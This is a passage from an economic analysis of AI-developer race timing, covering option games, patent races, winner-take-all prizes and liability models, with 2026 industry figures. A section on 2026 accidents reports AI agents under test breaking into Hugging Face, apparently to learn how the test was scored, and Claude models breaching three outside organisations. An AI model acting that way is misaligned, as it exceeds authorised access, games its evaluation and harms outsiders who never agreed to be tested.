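Customers normally reach an AI model through the developer's own servers or a cloud provider's, so the developer can cut off their access. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) relies on this ability in its model of two firms, which each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it privately first. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it in the next period and it does no further harm.

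In this model a release is partly an experiment, and a rival can learn from it for free if the two systems are likely to share the same faults. Competition can then push the firms either way. When private tests are accurate, both firms may release too early to win customers. When the tests are poor and one firm's release would tell the other a lot, each may wait for the other to try first, and fewer firms release early than would be best for their joint profit. (Their joint profit leaves out most of the harm to everybody else, so fewer releases may still suit the public.)

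The assumption that a firm can withdraw its system describes Argon's first thirteen days well. It fits less well once thousands of businesses have built a model into their work, because cutting them off would hurt them and send them to a competitor. Withdrawal also can't undo what the model has already done. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it can't withdraw the model, because anyone may have kept a copy. And once a developer has shown that a model can do something, its rivals know it is possible and worth attempting.

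A company's spending and the danger from its model thus become irreversible at different points. The company commits most of its money when it signs contracts for data centres, years before it knows what it will train there. The danger may become irreversible only at a wide release, or earlier if the model can do damage inside the company. In the standard option-game model, both become irreversible at the same instant, so the fear of wasting the investment of 100 also delays the risky act. That fear does less to delay an AI developer, which has already committed most of its money by the time it takes the risk.

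### Paying a little now to decide later

An early payment often buys only the right to decide later. Economists call this a compound option, or an option on an option. For example, a tenant who leases a site with a power connection can still choose what to put in the building and when.

The example from the first section shows how this changes the race. Suppose the cost of 100 comes in two parts. A deposit of 10 secures first place in the queue for power and chips, and a second payment of 90 builds the system that earns the income. A firm that holds the first place has nobody to fear. By the lone firm's formula, with a cost of 90, it makes the second payment when demand x reaches 7.2. The other firm still faces the full cost of 100 and half the market, so it enters at 16 as before. Until x reaches 7.2, holding the first place is worth

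(x/7.2)² × 90 − (x/16)² × 200 = 0.955x².

The second term is the expected loss when the follower arrives. Being the follower is worth (x/16)² × 100, or 0.391x². First place is therefore worth 0.564x² more than second place. This difference reaches the deposit's price of 10 when x is about 4.21.

The firms race to pay the deposit when demand reaches 4.21, and the leader waits until demand reaches 7.2 to spend the remaining 90. In the game with one payment, the leader spent the whole 100 at 5.33. With no drift, demand climbs from 4.21 to 7.2 in 58% of cases. In the other 42%, the leader never makes the second payment and loses only its deposit. A smaller deposit makes the gap between the two payments longer.

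| Deposit | Second payment | Leader pays the deposit at x = | Leader makes the second payment at x = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 3.25 | 7.60 |
| 10 | 90 | 4.21 | 7.20 |
| 20 | 80 | 5.06 | 6.40 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

With a deposit of 5, the race starts when demand is still below 4, the level at which the whole project would break even. If the deposit is at least a third of the cost, splitting the payment makes no difference.

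The firms gain nothing from the split. When x is 4.21, the leader's position is worth 16.9 before subtracting the deposit and 6.9 after, and the follower's is also worth 6.9. Rent equalisation still holds, and the firms waste as much value as they would without the split, by paying a small sum far too early. But the split does delay the second step, which matters to anyone worried about that step. A lone firm would have no reason to pay the deposit early, unless construction takes so long that it has to start before the firm knows whether it wants the building.

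All this depends on the deposit keeping the rival out. If both firms have paid 10 and neither payment reserves anything, they are back in the game with one payment, at a remaining cost of 90, and the leader moves at 4.8, earlier than 5.33. If both have already spent 50, the leader moves at 2.67. Money that every competitor has already spent makes the last step cheaper for all of them, so one of them takes it sooner.

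Frontier developers seem closer to this second case. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all spent heavily on data centres, and none has shut the others out by doing so. The effect is weaker if a chip can earn money from customers, because a training run then costs the company that income, even though it has already paid for the chip.

### What happens to a firm that falls behind

In the standard model, a firm enters in a single step. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies firms that work towards an invention over time and can therefore be ahead or behind.

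In their simplest race, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. The patent would repay one firm's research, but not that of two firms that both persist to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier. If both keep going, the early firm is the first to gain enough experience that staying in would pay even against a rival that never quit. The late firm would still lose money by staying at that point, so it would have to quit. Because it can foresee this, it quits at the start to avoid the expense. A head start of one day is enough to decide the race, even though the late firm might have been lucky and made the discovery first if it had stayed in.

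The result changes when the research has two stages and a lucky firm can overtake in the first. Suppose the patent is worth 100, each stage costs 10 a year, and a firm completes either stage at a rate of 0.3 a year. At a discount rate of 4%, a firm that is alone in the second stage has a position worth (0.3 × 100 − 10)/(0.04 + 0.3), or 58.8. If both firms are in the second stage, each position is worth 20/(0.04 + 0.6), or 31.3.

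Both firms compete at the start because whichever finishes the first stage may win 58.8. Once one firm has finished it, the other can hope for only 31.3, at a rate of 0.3 a year. That gives an expected 9.4 a year, less than the 10 a year that the research costs, so it gives up. If the patent were worth 110, the expected gain would be 10.8 a year and the firm would continue. A fairly small change in the prize can therefore determine whether a laggard gives up.

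Fudenberg and colleagues also show that a firm can catch up if its rival learns of its work only after a delay. In each period, a firm can take one step or two, and it must choose before it sees the other's choice. Suppose the prize is 12, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. If the leader always took a single step, the follower would take a double step and draw level. If the leader always took a double step, the follower would quit, and the leader would no longer need the double step. In equilibrium, the leader takes a double step half of the time and the follower gives up two times out of three, but the follower still wins one race in twelve. A follower two steps behind the leader gives up at once, and as the delay shrinks to nothing, so does one that is only slightly behind. Since AI developers can see little of each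 other's progress, a laggard has more reason to stay in than it would in a fully transparent race.

Several other economists found that effort depends on the gap between competitors. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and competition affects it at most in the first stage. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added luck to the race, and found that the leader worked harder than the follower and both worked harder as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

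*Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model in a laboratory, and participants did not follow it very closely. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap grew. Google did not behave like a discouraged laggard in 2026 either. It released no flagship model between February and the end of September, but it raised its investment plan by $20 billion over the same months. A company that also needs its chips for search and cloud customers can stay in the race longer than the firms in these models, which spend money only on the race.

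Moving just before the rival therefore matters much less than it does in the standard model. A firm that misses that moment by a day loses a one-stage race, but if there are several stages it can try to win the next one, so it has less reason to rush any single step. It may still work at full speed throughout, and in the models of Harris and Vickers, two firms that are level do not hold back.

### The case for a single decisive step

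Developers spend gradually, but one step could still matter more than the others. One candidate is the automation of AI research. If a developer's internal model speeds up work on the next model, the developer gains a lead that it can use to get further ahead. Choi and colleagues list this feedback as one reason the first mover may keep its advantage. Fortune cites reporting that Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that better coding models were a step towards AI systems that can improve themselves.

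Google says that Argon raised the number of code changes that AI agents submit inside the company by more than 35%, and that engineers had to undo almost a third fewer. These are the company's own figures, and code changes are only one part of research. If the effect were strong enough, the decisive move would be a developer's first internal use of such a model. Everything before it would be preparation, and the public release would come too late to change which developer was ahead. Rivals that could anticipate this first use would have the same reason to move before each other as the firms in the standard model.

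The other candidate for a decisive move is crossing a danger threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm advances its technology continuously until it stops for good, so there is no entry date. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this amounts to a disaster that strikes when technology reaches some unknown level, and they mention an AI that begins to improve itself rapidly as the starkest case.

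Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of ten steps. The first step carries a 10% risk of disaster. If the first five steps are safe, the sixth carries a 20% risk, and if the first nine are safe, the tenth is certain to end in disaster. The decisive step may cost the same as the others and look the same from outside.

The standard model still doesn't fit this second kind of decisive step, because nobody can plan to reach an unknown threshold just before a rival does. Firms choose how far and how fast to go, and learn which step was decisive only after taking it. Research automation fits the logic of preemption much better, since developers can aim for it and expect to profit from it.

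### What evidence would tell the two pictures apart

If research automation is decisive, the developer with the best internal model should need less and less time to develop each new generation with a given amount of computing power, while its rivals do not speed up as much. If all developers speed up together, the gains are spreading and the race still has many steps. To tell which is happening, outsiders would need to know when each model went into internal use, not just when it was released. Evaluators inside the companies could record those dates.

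The behaviour of laggards is a weaker test. If developers believed a rival had already made the decisive move, they should cut their research or sell their chips to others. In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive said that the company would invest "meaningfully more" in 2027, which suggests that it doesn't think the race is over. But Amazon rents computing power to other developers, so it might say the same even if one of those customers had already won.

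One could judge how reversible a release is by what developers do after they discover a serious fault. A release is a small step if they regularly withdraw models or narrow access and customers come back. But if they patch the model and leave it running because they can't risk losing customers, the release is a commitment, even if their terms of service allow them to withdraw it.

A danger threshold is the hardest to test for. If accidents grew steadily worse as models improved, that would suggest the risk builds up gradually, and developers would have some warning. A record without accidents is much less informative. In the example with ten steps, each safe step makes the next one more dangerous. But if the threshold could lie at any level and the chance of crossing it is the same at every step, given that all earlier steps were safe, a safe step doesn't change the risk of the next one.

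## Does the first developer take the whole prize?

If one developer automated AI research before the others, how much its rivals lost would depend on what was left for whoever came second. In the example from the first section, that is k, the share of a sole investor's income that each firm earns once both have invested. So far k has been 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, setting the value of leading equal to the value of following gives

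p = 8/(2 − k),

where p is the preemption threshold.

| Share k | First firm invests at x = | Second firm invests at x = | Value of either position when the first firm invests | Chance that demand then never reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | never | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4.44 | 40 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 5.33 | 16 | 11.1 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 6.67 | 10 | 44.4 | 17% |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100 | 0% |

Winner-take-all competition (k = 0) removes the value of waiting, while at k = 1 firms have no reason to hurry. At k = 0, half the time the leader has paid 100 to enter a market that a lone firm would never have entered. Changing k alone can move the entry date anywhere from 4 to 8.

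k is each firm's earnings as a fraction of what one firm would earn alone, which can differ from its market share. At k = 0.8, the two firms together earn 1.6x because the second brings in customers the first would not have reached, but each could have exactly half the market. If the second firm's entry sets off a price war, the two may earn less together than one would alone, and k falls below 0.5.

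Tan assumes that the follower's share in frontier AI is close to zero, and Gan models the competition as a contest for a prize. The case for such assumptions depends on what the prize is. A developer might have to share customers with rivals but still have no equal in AI research, or help its government gain a military advantage that no other state can match.

### Revenue from customers

In the autumn of 2026, at least two frontier developers had very large sales. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* Its quarterly revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), and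 reached about $16.96 billion in the third. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion. Axios reported a similar figure for OpenAI in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026).

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its filings for a stock-market listing, while Axios relied on unnamed sources for OpenAI's. Recurring revenue also projects current sales forward instead of adding up past sales. But even a large error in the OpenAI figure would leave both companies with tens of billions each.

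The commercial lead also looks easy to lose. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI by the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks people disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If customers change supplier that readily, being first with a good model does not secure their business for long.

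Valuations are weak evidence of whether investors expect one developer to take the whole prize. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in November 2026, and Reuters reported in September, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking money at a similar valuation. Investors might pay those prices if they expected the two companies to share the market, or if they expected one of them to take a prize worth $2.8 trillion and gave each an even chance.

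Leads in capability have been short too. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models led it in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents this as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

However, these are changes in the leading model, and often one OpenAI model replaced another. On Epoch's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for about three weeks in late 2025, and OpenAI seems to have led for nearly all the rest of the period from August 2025 to June 2026. Epoch also counts even a tiny difference as a change of lead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had taken first place by one point, Anthropic's first lead since June 2024. A later version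 of Epoch's table puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, with a margin of error of several points on each score.

The gaps between developers are therefore better evidence than the count of 17. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April, it was five points ahead of Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic had drawn level 47 days later. (In September, GPT-6 Astra raised the top score to 167.)

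Developers that publish their models' weights are further behind, but not by much. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best of these open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. The four-month figure may understate the gap, since OpenAI took more than eight months to add about as many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) compares the pattern to a rubber band that keeps pulling the laggards forward. He expects it to last only while laggards can copy frontier models more cheaply than the leaders built them.

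The leaders may be helping followers catch up by selling them model answers to train on. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. It adds that these customers probably include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers.

Falling prices are harder to interpret. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) report that OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of output by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4's release. They describe the 2024 market as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Such prices show that no firm has a monopoly, but in the option game they also reduce what the follower can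 expect to earn. If a second entrant can expect only a price war, k is near zero, the second firm stays out, and the race to be first is as intense as it can be. Developers kept entering anyway, which suggests that they expected to offer something different or were paying for a place in a later, more profitable market.

By 2026 the comparison with Bertrand competition looked too bleak, at least for Anthropic. Its operating loss for the first nine months was about $1.26 billion, or 4% of revenue, after a loss of $5.22 billion on revenue of only $2.55 billion a year earlier. (Its net loss was far larger, about $104 billion, but most of that came from a revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments.)

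A market with two large sellers in 2026 could still end up with one. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. They see similar pressure toward concentration in AI, because the cost of a frontier model keeps rising, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Anthropic alone has about $900 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Choi and colleagues add that customers may find it harder to leave once AI agents have learned their habits and preferences.

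Other forces that made platforms into monopolies are weaker here. A person who uses ChatGPT gains little when somebody else joins, and Korinek and Vipra do not think user data is the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can favour a lagging firm if each extra batch adds little enough. The market is also growing, which leaves room for more firms.

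For revenue alone, then, winner-take-all is a poor description of 2026. A k of one half or somewhat more seems closer, but nobody can measure k directly because that would require knowing what OpenAI would earn without Anthropic.

### A lead in research

A research lead could be harder to share if a better internal model speeds up work on the next one, as the previous section described. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and say it requires that the difficulty of further progress not rise too fast.

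A small example illustrates the condition. Suppose the first generation of a model takes 12 months to develop, each new generation makes research 50% faster, and each takes 20% more work than the one before. The second generation then takes 12 × 1.2/1.5 = 9.6 months, and the eighth takes about two and a half months. A rival that follows the same path six months later starts half a generation behind. When the leader finishes the eighth generation, the rival is two generations behind, though the delay is still six months. If each generation instead takes 80% more work than the one before, the eighth takes 43 months, and a six-month delay hardly matters.

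The leader in this example ends up with a technology its rival cannot match, and if customers care enough about the difference, k is close to zero. Korinek and Vipra also consider a model that improves itself without human help, which they think would create a large monopoly.

Anthropic has published some evidence that the loop is starting. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mint reports, citing the company's prospectus, that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

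But Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, and it should have jumped if research had become anything like 45 times as fast. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both sets of results. Engineering may be speeding up while choosing what to try and judging the results remain slow, which would limit the overall pace of research.

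Anthropic has not gained a large lead over its rivals either. Its 26% figure is from the same quarter in which Mowshowitz thinks it did badly against OpenAI. Faster research may take more than a few months to show up in products, or the other developers may be automating at about the same rate.

Korinek and Vipra suggest weakening the loop by making developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. In the example with two investors, a policy that raised k from 0.5 to 0.8 would delay the first investment from 5.33 to 6.67. The policy would also give more people powerful tools, which Korinek and Vipra acknowledge could be unsafe.

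### Military and political dominance

Much of the talk about winning an AI race is about states, and it usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental task a person can. Späth, who writes for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. The term comes from elections in which the candidate with the most votes takes the seat and the others get nothing. He does not apply it to other states, which he thinks can get good enough AI without building frontier models themselves. So k may differ between players in the same race.

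The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the second state would be left with nothing. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy practically all of its rival's weapons at once, with a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon allows that the leading state might gain an enormous economic advantage and much stronger conventional forces, but he argues that it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

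If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that comes second keeps its territory and government, which are much of what it feared losing. His argument does not extend to states without nuclear weapons, and it leaves open how economic dependence might affect a country that nobody invades. He worries more about AGI that helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons or undermine whole societies. The leading state would face those dangers too.

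Even a false belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous, because a state, unlike the follower in the option game, can attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. A government that thought its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it might strike the rival's data centres first, and Miles Brundage gives a similar warning. The threat of attack makes an obvious lead less valuable, since the leader may have to defend it, and gives the leader a reason to hide its progress.

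Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that haste is itself the problem, because competitors already cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on transparency, and a state that believes the winner will take the whole prize has little reason to be transparent.

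A company would not receive this prize directly. An AI developer cannot disarm a foreign country on its own, and a government that believed national survival was at stake would probably not leave the system under private control. The fear of dominance therefore affects a developer's timing mostly through what its government funds, permits or demands.

### What developers believe they could win

Firms choose their dates before they know what the prize will turn out to be, so the date depends on what they expect. Suppose both firms in the example think that k is probably 0.8, but that there is a chance q that the first investment turns out to be decisive and leaves the follower with nothing. They learn which it is only after the leader has invested. The condition for the preemption threshold becomes

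x − 4 = (1 − q) × 0.06x².

| Chance q that the first move is decisive | First firm invests at x = |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.67 |
| 5% | 6.17 |
| 10% | 5.84 |
| 25% | 5.23 |
| 50% | 4.65 |
| 100% | 4 |

Even a one-in-four chance of a decisive advantage lowers the threshold for the first investment more than half of the way from 6.67 to 4. Firms that consider such an advantage unlikely may therefore behave much like firms that are sure of it.

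When a firm invests also depends on what it believes about its rival. Suppose firm A puts q at 50% and firm B puts it at zero. B does not want to invest first while demand is below 6.67. If A knows this, it can wait until demand is just short of 6.67, whereas it would have invested at 4.65 against a rival who shared its view. In this example, the race starts early only if both firms put q at 50%, or if one does and wrongly thinks the other does too. Public talk of a winner-take-all race can therefore bring investment forward even if most people who hear it are sceptical.

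Choi and colleagues find a similar effect in their model of release dates. For some parameter values, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so both may wait or both may release early. They call the early-release outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. It can arise when a firm learns more from its own private tests than from watching a rival's release, because the rival's early release then makes the firm more inclined to release early too.

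Some developers seem to believe in a decisive research lead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", so that its models improve their successors, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A prospectus both promotes a company and lists its risks, so this is imperfect evidence of what Anthropic's leaders think. Rivals can also read the prospectus and may plan accordingly.

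The lead on Epoch's index has changed 17 times, and none of those leads lasted. That should lower estimates of q, but by less than it seems. Suppose every new leading model had the same unknown chance of being decisive, and we initially considered every value of that chance equally likely. After 17 models that weren't decisive, the estimate for the next one would be one in 19, or about 5%. Even a 16% chance per model would produce 17 failures in a row one time in 20.

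None of the 17 models could carry out AI research without people. If a lead becomes permanent only once a model can do that, no developer has yet held that kind of lead, and the turnover up to 2026 is hardly evidence about it. A developer can therefore accept every figure on revenue, turnover and open models and still put q at 10% or 25%.

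## Who pays when a developer moves too early?

In the standard model, only the firms lose when they invest too early. When fear of a rival lowered the threshold for the first investment from 8 to 5.33, the two firms' combined value fell from 33.3 to 22.2, while customers got the product sooner.

An AI developer can also hurt people who have no share in its profits. Suppose that, in the same example, each investment causes 50 in damage to outsiders and the investor pays for none of it. A lone firm still invests when x reaches 8. If it had to pay for the damage, its cost would rise from 100 to 150, and it would wait until x reached 12. So even a firm without rivals moves too early, at least if customers pay roughly what the product is worth to them. Competition lowers the threshold further, from 8 to 5.33.

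Making every investor pay for the damage solves only the first of these problems. The race lowers the investment threshold by a third regardless of the cost, so at a cost of 150 the first firm invests at 8 instead of 12. To delay that investment until 12, a court would have to charge each firm 125 for damage of 50.

### What the accidents of 2026 cost, and whom

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

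Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests went back to April and that one model's code ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

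The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in any test. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and was the first to bear the cost of detecting and repairing the break-in. The damage does not seem to have ruined the company, since Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

The developers also faced consequences. OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a planned release. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company over the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but that inquiry may not be a response to the accident, because Axios reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

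Customers do not seem to have punished either company much. The Business Times put OpenAI's annual revenue rate above $40 billion in mid-August. The later Axios figure of nearly $70 billion is uncertain, but it does not suggest that many customers left. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half between the second quarter and the third, when it disclosed the break-ins. Businesses may have judged that a failed test had little bearing on the product they were buying, or they may have had no safer supplier.

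Competition may not have caused these accidents, since a company with no rivals can also set up a test badly. But they show that testing can harm outsiders. In most models of release timing, holding back a system to test it counts as caution, and the system can't hurt anyone until it goes on sale.

### What the law makes a developer pay

In the United States, claims for this kind of harm fall mostly under state law. The injured party usually has to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss. That is difficult when even the developer cannot fully explain why its system acted as it did, and when few courts have dealt with similar cases.

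The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter. It counts software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system does not have to prove negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. However, only individuals can claim compensation under it, for losses such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of private data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025.

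Even if a developer were legally liable for every loss, courts could not collect more than it owns. US agencies have commonly valued a life at more than $10 million when assessing safety rules. By that measure, a disaster that killed a million people would cost over $10 trillion. That is more than seven times the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic each hoped to be worth, and much of that value would disappear in the disaster. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so a disaster that bankrupts the company costs them the same whether it kills a million people or a hundred million.

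Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, because an insurer would charge a careless developer more. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and they would have little experience on which to base their prices.

### One developer, two periods

Choi and colleagues show how far partial liability can distort a release date. They start with a two-period model of a developer that has no rival. The developer's system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns the developer 1 in each period and gives customers a benefit of C (here not the cost of investing). An unsafe system does harm D to society in the period of its release, and the developer pays L of that. The developer then withdraws the system, which ends the harm.

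The developer can instead spend the first period testing the system privately (beta testing). The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one as unsafe. If the test finds no problem, the developer may release the system in the second period.

If both periods count equally, releasing at once is worth

2(1 − λ) − λL,

and testing first is worth

(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L,

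or nothing if that is negative, because the developer can abandon the system. Society faces the same choice, with 1 + C in place of the developer's profit of 1, and D in place of L. The developer therefore chooses what is best for society when the two ratios match:

L = D/(1 + C).

The right liability is smaller than the harm, because the developer receives only part of the benefit. If customers gain 3 in each period, the harm is 40, and the test catches 80% of unsafe systems, the right liability is 40/4 = 10.

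| Liability L | Releases at once if the risk is below | Tests first if the risk is below | Above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 50% | Never releases |
| 10 | 11% | 33% | Never releases |
| 40 | 3% | 11% | Never releases |

Even without a competitor, a developer with a liability of 5 skips the test when the risk is 15%, although society would want it to test first. The same happens if the law demands 10 but the developer owns only 5. At a liability of 40, the developer abandons the system when the risk is 20%, although society would want it to test the system and perhaps release it.

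Releasing also yields information. In the standard model a firm learns by waiting, but here a developer learns nothing by simply waiting, something by testing, and everything by releasing. With a liability of 10 and no test available, a release for a single period would be profitable only if the risk were below 9%. With a second period to follow, the developer accepts a risk of up to 17%, because a safe system goes on earning and an unsafe one does no further harm. The prospect of learning more therefore leads to an earlier release, whereas in the standard model it delays investment.

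This reasoning assumes that the developer still exists in the second period and that the harm ends when the system is withdrawn. Those assumptions fit a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but not a first accident that is a catastrophe, because nobody could then use what was learned from it.

### Two developers with similar faults

Choi and colleagues then add a second developer. If both release at once, they share the market and the liability equally. If only one does and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other arrives. The faults of the two systems may be correlated, because developers build on similar methods. The correlation ρ runs from 0, where one system's safety reveals nothing about the other's, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe. The probability that both are safe is

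(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

The model compares what competing developers do with what would maximise their joint profit. It focuses on cases where an untested release loses money in the first period, because otherwise even cooperating developers would release at once.

The effect of competition is easiest to see when tests are perfect. Developers acting together would then have no reason to release early, because the tests will show whether each system is safe. For example, if the risk is 56% and the liability is 1, an untested release loses an average of 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 in the first period. If both systems turn out to be safe, a first mover that keeps 80% of the market has 30 percentage points more than it would with an equal split. This advantage is worth 0.3 times the probability that both are safe.

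| Correlation | Both systems safe | Value of going first | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.058 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.095 | Both wait, or both release |
| 1 | 44% | 0.132 | Both release |

With full correlation, the advantage of going first exceeds the loss of 0.12, so each developer releases whatever the other does. With a correlation of 0.5, fear of missing out drives the race. Neither developer would release alone, but one that expects the other to release also expects half the market and half the liability, so its loss falls to 0.06 and releasing becomes the better choice.

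A head start helps a developer only if its rival also reaches the market. If the rival's system is unsafe, a developer with a safe one will have the market to itself in the second period even if it waited. The more closely the safety of the two systems is correlated, the more likely a safe system is to face a safe rival, and the more valuable a head start becomes.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the risk. Full correlation more than doubles the chance that both systems are safe when the risk is 56%, but raises it only from 81% to 90% when the risk is 10%. So similar methods are a weak reason to expect a race if both developers already think their systems are very probably safe.

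Sharing the liability equally is also a questionable assumption for a catastrophe. In this model, two unsafe systems with half the market each do no more harm than one unsafe system with the whole market. That may be right for bad advice, where harm grows with the number of users. But a system that escapes its developer's control could do the same damage with half as many customers. In the example, if each developer had to pay in full for its own unsafe system, the loss from joining a rival's release would be 0.34 instead of 0.06, and the second developer would wait for its test.

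### When each waits for the other

Imperfect tests can produce the opposite problem, where both developers wait even though they would earn more in total if one released. Suppose the two systems have the same faults and the tests catch only 75% of unsafe ones. At a risk of 63%, the developers would earn a total of 0.110 if one released now and 0.094 if both tested first. But the one that released would get only 0.036 of the 0.110, while its rival would get 0.074 by watching. Each would get 0.047 if both tested first, so neither wants to be the one that releases.

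Better tests remove this reluctance but can create a race. At a risk of 57%, both developers release immediately whether the tests catch 75% of unsafe systems or 90%. With the 75% tests, releasing immediately also maximises their joint profit. With the 90% tests, they would earn 0.161 each if both waited, but they still release immediately and earn 0.145 because each wants to be first.

For a liability of 1 and two periods that count equally, Choi and colleagues find three regimes. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, premature entry can occur at risks between 50% and about 62%. Between 62% and 73%, too few developers may release. Above 73%, neither developer releases in the first period, with or without cooperation, so competition causes no distortion. Within the first two ranges, the accuracy of the tests and the correlation determine whether the distortion occurs. These regimes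 leave out races caused by the fear of missing out, which can also occur at somewhat higher risks. A larger share for the first mover extends the range of premature entry, up to a risk of 67%.

These percentages assume a liability no larger than one period's profit, so they do not predict how much risk real developers would accept. The three regimes also compare competition only with what would be best for the developers. If the harm to society is large enough, society would want both developers to wait in all three regimes, even where releasing more often would earn the developers more.

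Liability alone cannot prevent the premature releases, because it leaves the first mover's advantage in place. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing that advantage by supporting open-weight models, and encouraging more varied technology by giving academic researchers computing power and data. Where fear of missing out would still cause a race, they see a case for directly regulating risky releases. This advice does not fully address the accidents of 2026, because the model assumes that beta testing never hurts anyone. A rule that delayed release but did not restrict internal tests would not have protected Hugging Face.

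### How much of the haste comes from competition?

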